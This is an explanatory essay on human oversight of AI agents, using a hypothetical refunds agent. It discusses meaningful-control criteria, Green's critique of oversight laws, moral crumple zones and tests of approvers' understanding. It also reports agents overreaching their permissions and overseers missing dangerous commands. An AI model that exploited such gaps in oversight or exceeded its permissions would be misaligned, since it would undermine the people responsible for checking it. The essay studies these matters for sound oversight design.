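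A changed case can test the operations agent in the same way. A tester could take a late order for which the agent correctly paid €80, add an earlier compensation payment to the customer's record, and run the case again. If the agent still pays, it isn't tracking the reason for the exception. In a month when no customer had already received compensation, all its payments would be correct, so its ordinary results might never show this fault. No system responds perfectly, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone may have to set a threshold for how reliable a system must be.

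An agent can also respond to immediate reasons and miss broader ones. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, such as a full calendar, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom the leader has a duty to supervise. The operations agent might have a plausible reason for each refund claim it rejects, while most of the rejected customers had ordered from the second warehouse. The head of refunds could review every rejection separately and not notice this pattern.

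Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. A company would fail this condition if its engineer understood the agent but felt no responsibility for refunds, and its head of refunds accepted responsibility but could not understand the agent.

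That person can still rely on other people's work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who depends on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. Before flying, the pilot should check, or have others check, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible. Before approving the standing rule, the head of refunds could ask which records the agent reads. If the product offers no way to find out, its designers are partly responsible for the missing warehouse.

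A company can meet one set of criteria without meeting the other. Suppose the payment service automatically rejects a second refund for any order. The company's system then tracks the reason for the exception, even if the head of refunds is on holiday. But the check doesn't make the head of refunds a more effective overseer by Sterz and colleagues' conditions.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

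In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) doubts that people can provide the oversight that laws require of them. Green examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies on algorithms in government, such as those that produce risk scores for judges deciding whether to release a defendant. The strictest policies call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the algorithm, understands it and considers other relevant information.

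According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably oversee algorithms in a way that improves decisions. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm's wrong recommendations more.

Green then argues that oversight rules make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can justify using a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it. Green thinks an algorithm too unreliable to use without many human corrections needs improvement, and that the agency should stop using it if it can't be improved enough.

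One of Green's examples is a 2016 ruling in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores in sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score that can't change any decision, and that if it can change decisions, the court should have examined more closely whether the score was good enough.

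Green wants evidence that oversight works before an agency adopts an algorithm. Researchers would first test the oversight with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the practitioners who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its justification, get approval through public review, and keep monitoring how people use the algorithm.

Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed. People have caught automated errors in some studies, and Green also cites a case in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. Another design, in which the machine narrows a decision to a few options and a person chooses among them, has improved accuracy on certain tasks. Sterz and colleagues also argue that critics and supporters can't productively debate whether oversight works until they define effectiveness.

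Baum and colleagues agree that reviewing each action of a fast agent is impractical, so they propose moving much of the oversight to before and after the agent acts. A person sets out the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the conditions for escalation, then inspects its record and revises them. This largely avoids Green's criticism, which is about human judgement at the moment of a particular decision. But the proposal is philosophical, and Baum and colleagues don't test how well people do the job. In Yan's trial, people who set rules in advance blocked less overreach than people who decided every action, which gives some reason to doubt that they would do it well.

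Green's evidence may also apply less strongly to refunds, because much of it concerns predictions that an overseer can't look up, such as what a defendant will do after release. The head of refunds can look up whether a customer has already received compensation. Still, the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so a company shouldn't assume that its approvers will notice even a mistake they could check. Green's demand for evidence before deployment is reasonable for the operations agent, though a public vote on a private company's refund software would be excessive.

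### Who takes the blame

Green is also concerned that oversight rules shift blame to the people with the least power. Police in Detroit arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The investigators could have been more thorough, but the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the police leadership and the companies were more responsible because they had chosen to deploy the system.

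The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone a "moral crumple zone" if they barely control a system but take the blame when it fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

Suppose the company asks the head of refunds to sign off a one-page summary of each week's payments. When the 30 duplicates are discovered, the signature makes the head of refunds look responsible, even though the summary could not have shown the duplicates. A comprehension test could make this worse, because the company could cite the pass as proof that the approver understood the risk.

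One safeguard is not to count such a signature as oversight. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats a claim of human oversight as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action. People's sense of responsibility also seems to depend on having a choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

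### Why approvers' own ratings are weak evidence

The easiest way to find out whether the head of refunds understands the policy is to ask. Experiments by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil suggest that the answer may not be very reliable. *Understanding, fast and shallow* reports that participants first rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

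People rated their understanding of how mechanisms work lower after trying to explain them. They had overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have found this "illusion of explanatory depth" in experts as well as novices.

One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. The head of refunds knows where to change the refund limit and could mistake this for knowing how the agent chooses whom to pay. Asking the agent for an explanation may not help, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns.

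A drop in someone's rating of their own understanding doesn't show exactly what they fail to understand. In three experiments reported in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023), people explained one thing and then rated their understanding of several. After trying to explain how a zip works, for instance, people also reported knowing less about how snow forms. A head of refunds who loses confidence after explaining the policy may have found a gap in their knowledge of it, or may just feel less knowledgeable in general. The explanation is more useful than the rating, because someone can compare it with what the software does.

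People may not notice when they have stopped checking. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that they might not realise it when very busy. Another recognised the problem only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. This fits the researchers' main experiment, in which participants were usually confident even when they had missed a fault.

### Tests with checkable answers

In a better test, the approver does something that others can check. The first three tests below come from published work. The other four are examples of what the company could do and have not been validated.

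| Test | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plant known errors in ordinary work | *R-BED* | Whether the approver catches faults under a realistic workload |
| Change one relevant fact in a case | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Whether the agent responds to the right reason |
| Run trials with practitioners before deployment | Green | Whether people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it |
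| Predict what the policy allows | Illustration | Whether the approver knows how the rules apply to unfamiliar cases |
| Name the worst permitted outcome | Illustration | Whether the approver sees how far the permissions reach |
| Find what changed between two versions | Illustration | Whether the approver can review an amendment |
| Stop the agent in time | Illustration | Whether the approver can intervene in practice |

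For the prediction test, the company writes 20 cases that the head of refunds hasn't seen and asks them whether the agent could make each payment without approval. The company gets the correct answers by running the cases through the policy software. The set might include a refund of exactly €100 and two €90 refunds for the same order. Someone who expects the software to block the second €90 payment may be describing what the company intended rather than the rule as written.

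The policy should allow about half of the cases, so that nobody can score well by answering "allowed" every time. The company could also use pairs of cases that differ in one fact, because a person who guesses would get both right only a quarter of the time.

The question about the worst outcome has no fixed answer, but the company can try out each suggested outcome in a test environment. The head of refunds might name a mistaken payment of €100. A better answer is that the total paid out has no limit of its own, so an agent that used all 10,000 of its weekly actions on €100 refunds could pay out €1 million in a week. If colleagues in finance or security can easily find something worse than the approver's answer, the approver hasn't understood how much the policy permits.

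In the comparison test, the head of refunds might receive two versions of a rule, one with a €100 limit per order and the other with a €100 limit per payment, and be asked whether the new version permits anything the old one didn't. A solver can establish the correct answer. Some pairs should differ only in wording, so that a person can't do well by answering yes every time.

The last test is a drill. Suppose the agent repeats the March refund task in a copy of the payment system, making one payment every ten seconds. If the head of refunds takes six minutes to notice the duplicates and another two to stop the agent, it will have made 48 payments. The company should also check whether any subordinate agents stopped too, and whether the head of refunds can find out which customers the agent paid.

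An approver who passes these tests may still become inattentive later. The students in the app-store experiment had passed a quiz but still became less careful over the weeks. The company also needs to plant errors in approvers' ordinary work to find out whether they stay alert. *R-BED* counts oversight only after a test of this kind, which also measures wrongful interventions and how quickly people escalate problems.

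### What a score of 18 out of 20 shows

Suppose the head of refunds gets 18 of the 20 predictions right. Let *p* be the share they would get right over a very large number of similar cases. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the value of *p* at which a score of 18 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time:

190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰ = 0.025

The three terms on the left are the chances of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 right. Solving the equation gives a lower end of about 0.68. The upper end, about 0.99, is the value at which a score of 18 or less would occur only 2.5% of the time. The score is therefore compatible with getting anywhere from about 1% to about 32% of such cases wrong.

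| Score | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% to 100% |
| 45 of 50 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% |

With a pass mark of 18, many people would also get the wrong result. Someone with a true rate of 80% has a 21% chance of passing, or 50% if allowed three attempts with new cases. Someone with a true rate of 90% has a 32% chance of failing a single attempt.

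The total score can hide a more dangerous weakness. Suppose the policy allows 10 of the 20 cases, and the head of refunds wrongly thinks it blocks two of them. They have recognised only eight of the 10 payments the agent could make, and the 95% interval for that rate is 44% to 97%.

These calculations assume that the test cases are an independent sample of the cases the approver will face. Twenty slightly different questions about the €100 limit would provide little more information than one, and none about whether the approver understands the rules on deletions.

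### Who sets the pass mark

The scholarly criteria don't set a pass mark, so the company must choose one. *R-BED* gives no credit for self-measured oversight when failure would have serious consequences. By that standard, neither the head of refunds nor the team that wants to deploy the agent should run the test. An internal audit team could run it and agree the pass mark with the people responsible for the possible losses. If mistakes would mainly hurt customers or workers, the company should consult them too.

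It is sensible to start by estimating how much harm an approver's mistakes would do, and to set the strictness of the test accordingly. Suppose the head of refunds reviews 1,000 refunds a year, of which 20 are wrong, and each wrong one costs €180. An approver who catches 60% of the wrong refunds loses the organisation €1,440 a year, and one who catches 90% loses it €360. The difference of €1,080 wouldn't justify much testing. But if each missed mistake published a customer's medical details, the weaker approver would allow six more leaks a year, and a much stricter standard would be reasonable.

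When the stakes are very high, raising the pass mark becomes impractical. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row to establish an error rate below one in 1,000. It would do better to remove the permission, limit the possible loss or require a second approval. *R-BED* sorts actions into four classes by reversibility, from those with no external effect to those that nobody can reverse, and the organisation declares the class at which human approval becomes necessary.

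Approvers should also have to answer some questions correctly, whatever their overall score. Someone who gets 19 of 20 predictions right but doesn't know that the agent can pay out an unlimited total shouldn't approve the policy.

A strict test can slow approvals, because if only two of ten employees pass, those two receive everyone's cases. If most people fail the same question, the problem may be the policy, and the company should try rewriting the policy before retraining or replacing the approvers.

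### Whether anyone needs to understand

Some would argue that an approver doesn't need understanding if the whole system catches enough errors. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) observes that people's understanding of how things work is coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. Science still succeeds because scientists learn to draw on what others understand. An approver could likewise rely on engineers, solvers and automated reviewers.

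This view has some support. In Anthropic's experiment, adding a person's approval to the automated reviewer's raised the share of dangerous commands caught by less than one percentage point. Green favours leaving decisions mainly to an algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decisions need little discretion, and warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. *Don't blame me* suggests that an overseer's knowledge may matter less when oversight is meant to improve performance than when it is meant to prevent ethical harm. An automatic check in the payment service would probably catch duplicate refunds better than a well-informed but tired head of refunds.

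However, someone has to decide what counts as an error before the company can measure how many errors it catches. If the company assesses the agent using only the main warehouse's records, it won't count missed refunds on late orders from the second warehouse. The measured catch rate could be excellent even though those customers never receive their refunds. To notice this, the company needs someone who knows how the business works and what the agent reads.

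People affected by a decision may also want a reason for it. A customer whose claim the agent wrongly rejected learns little from hearing that the system is right 99.9% of the time. Baum and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent's limits should have to answer for the harm it causes within their area of responsibility, even if they did nothing wrong. They distinguish answering for harm from being blamed for it. The head of refunds might justify the rejection, or admit it was wrong and explain why they couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

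The agent's provider may have to answer too, for instance if the software failed to enforce a sound policy. Baum and colleagues regard both as fully answerable, so the company couldn't excuse either by blaming the other. This would avoid some of the unfairness of a moral crumple zone, but only if the head of refunds had a real opportunity to take precautions. The account covers only one person in charge of the agent. Baum and colleagues say it needs further work before it can apply to an institution or to several people who share oversight, as they do in most large companies.

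A company can reasonably let employees approve actions they only partly understand if mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, and if it has measured how many errors get through. For accountability, it still needs at least one person who can explain what the agent is allowed to do and why, and who has the power to change those permissions. For high-risk agents, Baum and colleagues would delay deployment until effective oversight is possible.
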